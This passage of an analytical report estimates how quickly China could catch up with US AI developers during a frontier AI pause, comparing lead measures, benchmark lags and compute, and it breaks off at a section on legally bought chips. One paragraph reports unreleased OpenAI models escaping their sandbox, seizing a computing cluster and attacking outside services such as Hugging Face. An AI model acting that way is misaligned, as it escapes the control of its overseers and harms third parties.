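# How quickly a non-participating state could close the gap during a frontier AI pause

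## The question and the background it needs

A frontier AI pause is a halt to improving the most capable AI models. Governments could order one, or AI developers could agree to one themselves. Either way, a country that stays out could close the gap. If every American developer stopped training new frontier models today and Chinese developers carried on as before, how long would it take China to catch up?

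The catch-up time is how many months the leader could pause before the holdout draws level. The leader is the country whose developers are ahead when the pause begins and take part in it, and the holdout is the country that keeps developing. No country has tried to catch up during a frontier AI pause, so the catch-up time has to be estimated. If China needed five years to draw level, the United States could pause for one year and restart well ahead, but if China needed five months, American developers would restart behind.

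Nearly everyone who studies the problem assumes the holdout would be China, mostly because there is no other plausible candidate. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American and Chinese companies as "far and away the global leaders" in frontier models. If a country with no developer near the frontier refused to join a pause, the question of who is ahead would arise much later, if at all.

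### What building and running a frontier model takes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, which learn to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on their own. Because the frontier advances as better models are built, a non-participating state that matches the leader's model from last year can still be a year behind.

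Training sets a model's internal numbers, called weights. It begins with pretraining, a long stage on general data, and continues with practice on tasks that a program or a person can grade. Inference, which means running the finished model, also takes computing power every time someone uses it. The same chips can often do both jobs, so a country short of chips has to choose between training its next model and running the one it has.

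Computing work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10^15 of these operations a second at its peak, and might reach 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) would take a single H100 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 8,000 years, and would take a cluster of 100,000 about 29 days.

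Countries own chips of different makes and ages, and analysts add them up by converting each into H100-equivalents. A chip with twice the H100's speed counts as two, and a chip with a third of its speed counts as a third. The conversion is crude because it usually goes by peak arithmetic speed and leaves out how much memory a chip has and how fast it can pass data to other chips, which can determine whether ten weak chips can replace a few strong ones.

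In a paper on how the rivalry might stand in 2028, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, calls computing power "the most important ingredient" for frontier models. It says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, partly because of American export controls. Anthropic campaigns for those controls, so its ranking is not neutral, though few people in the field would put anything else first.

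The other ingredients are algorithms, people, data and electricity. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. Once a method is published, or someone who knows it changes employer, a rival can use it without repeating the experiments that found it. Researchers find these methods with increasing help from AI models. Data includes text, images and graded practice tasks. The cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw very roughly 150 megawatts, including cooling and the rest of the server hardware.

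A developer can also gain capabilities from somebody else's model through distillation. It sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Its model then picks up behaviour that would otherwise have taken experiments and computing power to develop. The method requires access to the stronger model and mostly passes on what that model can already do. During a pause, the holdout could therefore keep distilling the leader's existing models for as long as the leader sold access to them, but no stronger models would become available to distil.

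Governments can also influence these inputs through policy. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, sets out measures to extend the American lead. They include tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them, action against distillation by foreign rivals, better protection of model weights from theft, and enough electricity in the United States.

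### What exactly stops

People use "pause" for several arrangements that would affect the catch-up time very differently. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, say the industry has not agreed on what a standard for slower development would measure. It could measure model abilities, computing power use, or how companies divide their resources between serving current models and building new ones.

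In a full halt, the leader stops everything that would make its best model better and goes on running the models it has. In a slowdown, the leader keeps improving its models at a reduced pace. Some simple arithmetic shows how far apart the two are. Let L be the holdout's lag, in months of the leader's normal progress. Let v be the holdout's speed as a fraction of the leader's normal speed, and s the speed the leader keeps up during the slowdown. Then

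catch-up time = L / (v − s)

Suppose the holdout is 8 months behind and moves at 0.8 of the leader's normal speed. If the leader halts completely (s = 0), the holdout catches up in 10 months. If the leader slows to half speed instead, catching up takes almost 27 months, and if the leader slows only to 0.8, the holdout never catches up. The figures are invented and no real country moves at a constant speed, but halving the pace clearly shrinks the lead at well under half the rate that stopping does.

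It is harder to say how much a cap on research computing power would slow the leader. The cap would limit how many operations a developer may spend on experiments and training runs, but its staff could keep looking for better algorithms. The slowdown would therefore depend on how much of the leader's progress had come from computing power. IFP's own proposal is similar. Policymakers would identify the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and encourage any company that crossed one to move chips and staff to applications or safety work. IFP adds that AI might still improve much faster under such a regime than it does today.

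A delayed release changes even less. The developer trains its new model on schedule but withholds it from the public for a while, so anyone comparing public models would wrongly conclude that the leader had stopped. In *America First*, mtslive suggests that American companies could use such delays to slow the public frontier and keep their lead, if foreign developers depend heavily on what American models make public. mtslive calls the idea speculation and says the missing number is the proportion of a foreign developer's release that derives from the public abilities of American models. Any catch-up estimate depends heavily on that proportion.

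### The debate of 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not call for a pause. The next day, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 names and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). By mid-September there were close to 1,400 signatories.

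IFP finds three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with those risks. The claim about automation also bears on the catch-up question, because a six-month lead matters more when the field moves faster. The evidence for that claim was mixed. Anthropic's benchmarks showed its newest models on a steeper trend than before, but benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no speed-up as of August.

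That same July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of the closed environment they were running in, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute later reported milder incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated, but that both were also said to be working on more powerful models, so "pause" apparently did not mean a halt to all development.

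On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack would have been catastrophic if more capable models with the same faults had carried it out. The essay proposes outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as it can be verified. Pacing does not mean halting training, he writes, but he thinks an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend).

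In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further both in supporting limits on AI development and in opposing a pause. He proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI research by AI, but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he believed authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first. On the same day, Anthropic said it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. No particular incident had prompted the delay, which applied to one model at one company and was therefore much narrower than a national pause.

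*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that six weeks is a lot because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A lead of that size would cover a full halt of the "year or two" in the September essay only if China, working alone, advanced at no more than half the leader's normal speed. This mismatch does not refute Amodei, who wants a coordinated slowdown, but it does show why assessing a unilateral halt requires a better number than today's lag.

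Beijing rejected the idea, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Amodei's September essay had also asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Leicht and Singer think the refusal may not last, because Chinese companies could start to see dangerous behaviour in their own models. By November the White House had at least set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

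### The objection that a pause hands China the lead

President Trump answered Amodei within a day. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports a softer position from House Speaker Mike Johnson, who accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said that losing the American edge would threaten national security. Two days later, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Trump had described the whole push for a slowdown as a conspiracy to benefit China, while Chinese state media described it as an American plan to contain China.

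The conservative press made the same case at more length. The Washington Free Beacon editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) argues that pacing AI together with China would mean "ceding the American edge in AI development". It also applauds David Sacks, a White House adviser, for daring the companies to stop on their own if they were so worried, although a unilateral stop would presumably cede that edge faster.

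Leavy (2026) develops the objection in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. He argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight models (models anyone may download and modify) that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both routes. Inspections before release and recalls afterwards cannot accommodate a model that is already on a million hard drives. China already leads in open-weight models; users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

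The argument predates this dispute. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the technology industry has used it against regulation, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not. The people on the other side of the pacing debate also hold a version of the argument, and Amodei's reason for rejecting a pause is close to Trump's.

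Trump, Johnson and the Free Beacon's editors don't say how many months of pause would use up the lead. Without that number, nobody can tell whether a pause would lose the whole lead or only a tolerable part of it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he presses Amodei on the same point, asking which capabilities the lead is in, by how much, and for how long.

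An estimate has to begin by choosing which lead to measure, because a country can be behind on the best model and ahead on downloads. The next steps are to measure that lead today and to assess the non-participating state's resources, which are the chips it owns, the chips it can make, and its researchers. These resources determine how fast it would advance during a pause, which may well be slower than China advances now, while it can still learn from new American models and papers. The size of the lead and the state's speed together give the number of months it would need to catch up. Anyone needs that number before they can weigh the downsides of a pause of a given length, or ask whether losing the lead is the outcome to fear most.

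## Deciding what counts as closing the gap

Bauschard summarises Amodei's September essay as saying that democracies can slow AI development only by the size of their lead over China. How much they can slow down therefore depends on how that lead is measured. Bauschard lists twelve things a country can lead in, including cyberattack, robotics, consumer adoption and computing infrastructure, and notes that no single country has to lead in all of them. A non-participating state could match the leader's public models within a year and still own far fewer chips five years later.

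Three leads matter most for a pause: the deployed-model lead, the compute lead and resumption capacity. A pause affects each of them differently.

### Three kinds of lead

The deployed-model lead is the number of months since the leader's best public model was as good as the holdout's is now. People usually mean this lead when they say that China is six or nine months behind, because outsiders can test public models. The lead starts to shrink on the first day of a pause, but an analyst can see this only by counting back from the day the leader stopped rather than from today. If a holdout that was six months behind makes three months' worth of progress in the first three months of the pause, it reaches a level the leader passed three months before the pause. Half the lead is then gone, even though the leader passed that level six months ago.

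The compute lead is the ratio of the two sides' AI computing power. Stopping a training run doesn't change this ratio, which shifts only as one side makes or buys more chips or as old ones wear out. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine to one in America's favour. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts it at roughly seven to one, but puts America's lead in models at only six to nine months. A large compute lead can exist alongside a small model lead because even American companies use only a fraction of their computing power to train frontier models, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). The rest lets them serve more customers and try more approaches, which a country with few chips cannot do even if its best model is just as good.

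*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog post, equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. Public American and Chinese models have been closer together than that, probably because new methods spread between countries much faster than chips do.

The ratio also depends on whose chips the analyst counts. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects China to pool its chips in clusters of 100,000 or more, so that at least one Chinese developer comes close to its American rivals. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, well below the national ratio. Comparing the largest projects is more useful if the concern is a single huge training run, while national totals are better for judging how much AI each country could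 run.

Resumption capacity is how fast the paused side could advance once it restarts, given its chips, staff and stored research. The paused side can keep this capacity after losing its lead in deployed models. If it is faster than the holdout, it can restart level or even a little behind and pull ahead again. Parrack's case for a slowdown depends on this. He thinks the 3.5-fold advantage might make research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, and that America's lead in chips is worth years but its lead in research only a few months.

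### Models the public has not seen

Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and some models are never released. The leader's best public model may therefore be well behind its best internal model when a pause begins.

In July, the Chinese developer Moonshot said its new Kimi K3 model was comparable to the best American ones, such as Claude Fable. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations disputed this in the council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, citing a joint assessment by the American and British governments. But even if Moonshot was right, it had matched only the models that American companies had released.

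The holdout can withhold models too. If it expected the leader to restart as soon as the gap closed, it would have good reason to hide its best model, and the leader would then overestimate how much time it had.

A leader could also widen its lead in deployed models during a pause by releasing a model it had already finished. The holdout could then distil the stronger model, so the release would make the lead look larger while helping the holdout close it.

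*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a pause that covers internal models as well as released ones. Auditors would see test results for unreleased models, and some of the tests would be private so that companies could not easily game them. The group also suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. The public would then probably get each new model before the company's own researchers could use it. These measures would give a much better picture of the leader's capabilities, but auditors would have no such access in a country that refused to join.

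### Gan's four quantities

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leader and a holdout on a scale of capability. The scale runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, distinguishes four quantities:

- The capability gap is the distance between the two sides on that scale at one moment.
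- The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the holdout's current level.
- The catch-up time, as before, is how many months the leader could halt and still be ahead.
- Keeping the lead means being ahead at every moment until the leader reaches 1.

The capability gap and the calendar lag differ because progress in the model speeds up. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 on the capability scale, with about 15 months for the first half and 3 for the second. A holdout that trails by half the scale is therefore about 15 months behind when the leader reaches the halfway point, but only about 3 months behind when the leader reaches 1.

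Catch-up time can fall while the capability gap stays fixed. Gan supposes that both countries agree to halt and that their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the holdout broke the agreement at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it waited a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because it would have more chips to do the same work. The leader would therefore have less time to respond the longer the halt lasted.

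A leader can also keep its lead with almost no margin. In Gan's scenario, a leader that puts just 0.85% of its computing power into improving its models stays ahead all the way to 1. But its catch-up time is close to zero by the end, so any interruption could end its lead.

### Why a six-month lag need not mean six months

If a holdout slows down once the leader stops, it will take longer to catch up than the time by which it trailed the leader. In Gan's model, the holdout slows gradually because it gets less progress from the leader's work (diffusion) as the gap closes.

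In an invented example, the leader's models improve by one point a month before the pause. The leader halts with its best public model at 100, when the holdout's best model is at 94. The holdout has a ninth of the leader's computing power. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the holdout's own research adds a third of a point a month. Each month, diffusion closes another 11% of the remaining gap to the leader's public model.

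At first, diffusion adds about two thirds of a point a month, so the holdout advances one point a month, the leader's old pace. Once the gap is down to three points, diffusion adds only a third of a point a month, and the holdout slows to two thirds. It covers the first three points in under four months and the last three in just over six, drawing level after about ten months.

The catch-up time can also be shorter than the lag. With a six-month lag, Gan's main scenario gives a catch-up time of 12 months. If the holdout had been keeping pace entirely through its own research, it would need 6 months. If it also had as much computing power as the leader, it would need 4.4 months, because it could repeat the leader's work with more chips than the leader had at the time.

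The 12-month catch-up time in Gan's main scenario is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, which judges that the raw lead is about four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan set the strength of diffusion to fit a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. The model shows how both figures can be true, but it is not independent evidence for either.

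### One case and seven verdicts

Suppose the leader in the example had also finished a model at 103 just before the pause but had not released it. Ten months later, the holdout has matched the public model at 100 but still has only a ninth of the leader's computing power.

| Measure | Ten months into the pause | Has the holdout closed the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed-model lead | Best public models level at 100 | Yes |
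| Capability gap | 103 against 100 | No, 3 points remain |
| Calendar lag, counted back from the halt | The leader passed 100 three months before it stopped | No, 3 months remain |
| Catch-up time | 3 points to cover at a third of a point a month | No, 9 months remain |
| Compute lead | Nine to one | No, unchanged |
| Resumption capacity | One point a month against a third | No, if the leader has kept its staff and chips |
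| Keeping the lead | The leader's best model is still ahead | Not yet, and not at all if the leader restarts within 9 months |

Newspapers would report that day that China had caught up, which would be true of the models people can use. But the leader's unreleased model would still be three points ahead. The leader gained those points in three months, and the holdout would need another nine if it learned nothing about that model. If the leader released the model, it would immediately regain a public lead, but the holdout could then learn from the model and would catch up in about six months instead of nine. If the holdout stole the model's weights, it would catch up immediately.

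If the leader instead stayed paused for another 18 months, the holdout would reach 106 and be three points ahead. The leader would then restart at one point a month, while the holdout, with nothing left to copy, would still gain a third of a point a month. They would be level again after four and a half months.

These figures assume that each side's research speed stays constant. More chips, or more help from AI models, would let the holdout catch up sooner, but would also let the leader recover sooner.

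### Which measure suits which worry

The deployed-model lead is the first measure of commercial position, because customers can use only the models companies release. But Anthropic treats adoption and global distribution as separate leads, and a company that matches the best public model may not have enough chips to serve many customers. A chip shortage matters less for open-weight models, because the people who download them supply their own chips. The holdout could therefore catch up commercially while still far behind in computing power.

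For military use, an analyst needs to measure the capability gap on the particular task and include unreleased models, since armed forces might get access to models that the public cannot buy. Bauschard describes a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect, counter or recover from. Such a system would give China a serious advantage whatever its position on a general leaderboard. If the two sides' models were about equally good, America's compute lead would matter more. Parrack argues that America could then run about nine times as much AI, enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. Neither measure helps much in judging Amodei's fear of AI-driven drones, because drones also depend on factories, minerals and trained engineers.

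The worry about first arrival is that the holdout will be first to build an AI with some dangerous ability. Lifland (2026) notes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this is Amodei's reason for rejecting a pause, but argues for one anyway. The right measure depends on how far away that ability is. If it is just beyond the leader's best model, catch-up time matters most, because the holdout could reach it while the leader was still paused. If it is much further off, resumption capacity matters more.

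In Gan's modeled example of the distant case, the holdout develops throughout a 36-month pause and overtakes the leader. The leader still reaches the end of the scale first, 3.6 months after restarting, because it has kept adding chips and the holdout has nobody left to copy. By Gan's definition, the leader has nonetheless failed to keep its lead. Gan points out that finishing first matters little if a country could use a temporary lead to do decisive harm before either side reached the end.

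## Measuring how far behind the holdout is

Almost every estimate of China's position measures the lag between public models in calendar time. Estimates made in 2026 range from about five weeks to ten months. Most of that spread comes from the choice of tests.

### From points to months

A single benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) is a poor basis for a lag. The best models soon score close to 100% on it and look equal, and a developer may be strong at one kind of task and weak at another. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from exam statistics, where a table of pupils' answers is enough to estimate both how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works for AI. Each model has one number for capability. Each benchmark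 has one number for difficulty and another for slope, which is how sharply scores rise as models get better. Then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch chooses the capability and difficulty values that best reproduce all the known scores, so it can compare models that have not all been tested on the same benchmarks.

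To get a lag, an analyst takes the holdout's best score and looks up the date on which the leader first did as well. Epoch's list from May 2026 includes Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on April 20 and which scored 151.6. These are some of the American models that came out before it:

| Model | Release date | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 153.5 |
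| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 155.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | 157.7 |

Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, the first model to pass that score, came out 153 days earlier, so the lag was about five months. The leading model scored 157.7 when Kimi K2.6 came out, so the capability gap was 6.1 points.

Five months slightly understates Moonshot's lag, because Gemini 3 Pro scored almost two points higher than Kimi K2.6. A straight line from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro reaches Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6 in late September, which would make the lag nearly seven months. For this reason, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend to each country's models, though a smooth trend can hide a real jump.

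The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom, the model would have been more than eight months behind, and at the top it would have outscored every American model in the table. The intervals for the American models are lopsided in the same way, so some of the error is probably common to all the models, and common error matters less in a comparison. Epoch also recalculates old scores as new results come in. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 144.6 to 146.5 between two versions of the list. A lag estimated from one model on one index is probably accurate to within a couple of months at best.

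A gap in points does not convert to months at a fixed rate. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 trailed the best closed ones by four months and eight points on average. It likened the eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Percentage gaps are even less informative, because converting them into months requires knowing how fast the leader's score had been rising. Kimi K2.6's five-month lag corresponded to a gap of less than 4% of GPT-5.4 Pro's score. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6% for June, and Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives a gap of 2.7% on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

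### The estimates so far

Epoch's longest series compares Chinese and American models on the ECI from 2023 to December 2025. Every model at the frontier in those years was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks covering cyberattack, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). Its method resembles Epoch's but leaves out the slope. Each additional 400 points on its scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so if DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. The closest American match to DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, then eight months old. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's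 GLM-5.2* (2026), that Chinese model, released in June, most closely matched an American model that was six months old.

The most recent estimate, 93 days, is also one of the lowest. It comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used a combined index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best open-weight score, 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier.

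*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). On short tasks that each tested one skill, GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older. On a simulated attack against a whole company network, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

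UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. In a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. The agencies also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target machine, while Kimi K3 turned none. The published text doesn't give a lag in months, but McGuire at the Council on Foreign Relations reads the results as a lag of about six months. That fits Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which in October put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber version of the ECI.

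*How far behind are open models?* sets score thresholds, often five percentage points apart, on each of 17 benchmarks. It then counts the months between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. It reports public benchmarks separately from private ones, whose questions the testers keep secret.

| Source | Holdout's models | Tests | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|
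| Epoch AI | Chinese, 2023 to December 2025 | ECI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields, some tests private | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Four fields, some tests private | About 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight, 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
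| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight, 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI, provisional score | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
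| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

The measured gap depends a lot on whether the developer could see the tests. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about two months behind American models, but CAISI found that it was eight months behind. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. On three sets of public competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

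In the 17-benchmark analysis, too, the lag is nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones. The likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models fail to remove all the public test questions from their training data, or train their models towards the tests, or both. But private tests have their own biases, most of which exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve a slightly worse version. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems. CAISI avoids the hosting problem by running the downloaded weights on its own servers, and it still finds lags of six and eight months, longer than those from public tests. So the difference between public and private results looks real, but may be somewhat smaller than the 17-benchmark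 analysis suggests.

The choice of tasks matters almost as much. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and agent tasks (jobs a model carries out on its own over many steps). On that index, Kimi K3 was within seven weeks of the frontier. It was also among the best models at writing fast code for AI chips. But on FrontierMath it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results with the model, and scaling01 points out that 24 were for vision or agent tasks and none covered hacking, biology or very long documents. A company choosing a coding tool could reasonably conclude that Kimi K3 had caught up, and an official worried about cyberattacks could reasonably disagree.

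Several of the estimates also use open-weight models as a proxy for Chinese ones. This makes little difference at present. When the 17-benchmark analysis excluded all non-Chinese open-weight models, its results since mid-2024 hardly changed. But using the release date of the weights can overstate the lag, because a company may sell access to a model before it publishes them. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reports trying the model through Moonshot's own service on October 23, twelve days before the weights came out. Raschka counts a lag of 64 days, up to the release of the weights, but the model was already public at 52 days. If Chinese developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models, open-weight figures would be a much weaker measure of China's progress.

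The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 between November 4 and December 3 only because 29 days had passed. A lag grows by one day every day until the holdout releases a better model, and then it drops suddenly. Estimates made in the week of a Chinese launch therefore come out low. An average over several years, like Epoch's estimate of seven months, avoids this but may be out of date.

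None of these lags is measured from the day the leader finished its model. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. Anthropic launched it for selected partners on April 7 and released a similar but slightly weaker model, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June. An analyst could use any of these dates for when the leader reached roughly that level, and the choice changes the lag by up to three and a half months. This is an upper estimate because the February version may not have been quite the same model.

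### Whether the gap is growing

The gap in cyber capability narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. AISI found that open-weight models released from January to September 2025 lagged by six to ten months, and newer ones by four to seven. It warns that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will match American models' large jump in April 2026. Kimi K3's results suggest that they had not done so by July. Epoch's October figure of six to seven months is higher, but it is based on different tests, so it doesn't show whether the gap has widened.

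In general ability, the gap has stayed about the same or grown slightly. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, a difference too small to mean much. The trend is clearer in the 17-benchmark analysis, where the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has since grown on both public and private benchmarks.

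Raschka's figures for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, by contrast, show the gap shrinking. They also put R1 130 days behind at its release, but Kimi K3 only 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. scaling01 extended the trends on two indexes and forecast that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never catch up on the ECI. Neither forecast deserves much confidence, since each extends a line through a small number of recent models. But the difference between them suggests that Chinese developers are gaining mainly on the coding and agent tasks that the Artificial Analysis index favours.

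Gaps in points have been much less stable. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on a Chinese news site, describes two months in which Chinese developers released no flagship model. Kimi K3.1 Pro then cut the gap on the Intelligence Index from 12 points to three. By December 4 the gap was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. A new American model widens the gap in points at once, but it doesn't change the date on which the leader passed the holdout's current level, so the calendar lag kept growing by one day each day.

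### A starting range

A defensible estimate for December 2026 is that China's best public models are four to eight months behind America's in general ability, with a central estimate of six. The low end matches the ECI results for 2026, and the high end matches CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The AI Futures Project also uses four to eight months, and McGuire's estimate of six to eight months is in the upper half of that range.

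Raschka's three-month estimate falls below the range, but the Artificial Analysis index it uses leans towards the kinds of test on which Chinese models do best. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the lag on private tests was about 1.8 times the lag on public ones. If that ratio still holds, and if the index behaves like the public tests, a three-month lag would correspond to about five and a half months on private tests. The ten-month figure from private tests falls above the range, but the biases in those tests are a good reason not to extend the range that far.

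This figure measures the current lag rather than the time needed to catch up. scaling01 also estimated that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview about nine months after its April launch if the fastest Chinese developers kept to their own trends, or 11 months after it on the national trend. These estimates are roughly twice Kimi K3's backward-looking lag on the same index, and they are more relevant to planning a pause. But the trends come from a period in which American companies kept releasing better models for Chinese developers to learn from, partly through distillation.

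A broad private test of Kimi K3.1 Pro would do the most to narrow the range. The lag would be about three months if the model performed like Claude Fable 5.1 (September), six months if it performed like Claude Fable 5 (June), and more than seven if it only matched GPT-5.5 (April). The release of another Chinese flagship model could cut the estimated lag by several months in a day. Counting American models that companies have finished but not released would raise the estimate, perhaps by one to three months, based on how long Anthropic took to make Mythos Preview's abilities publicly available.

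## Counting the chips the holdout can already use

How quickly China could make up a six-month lag during a pause depends heavily on how much computing power it can use. There is no public inventory, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total, source by source, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents through roughly the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About a million of these are in data centres outside China, which Chinese companies use over the internet and which a foreign government could cut off.

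### Chips bought legally

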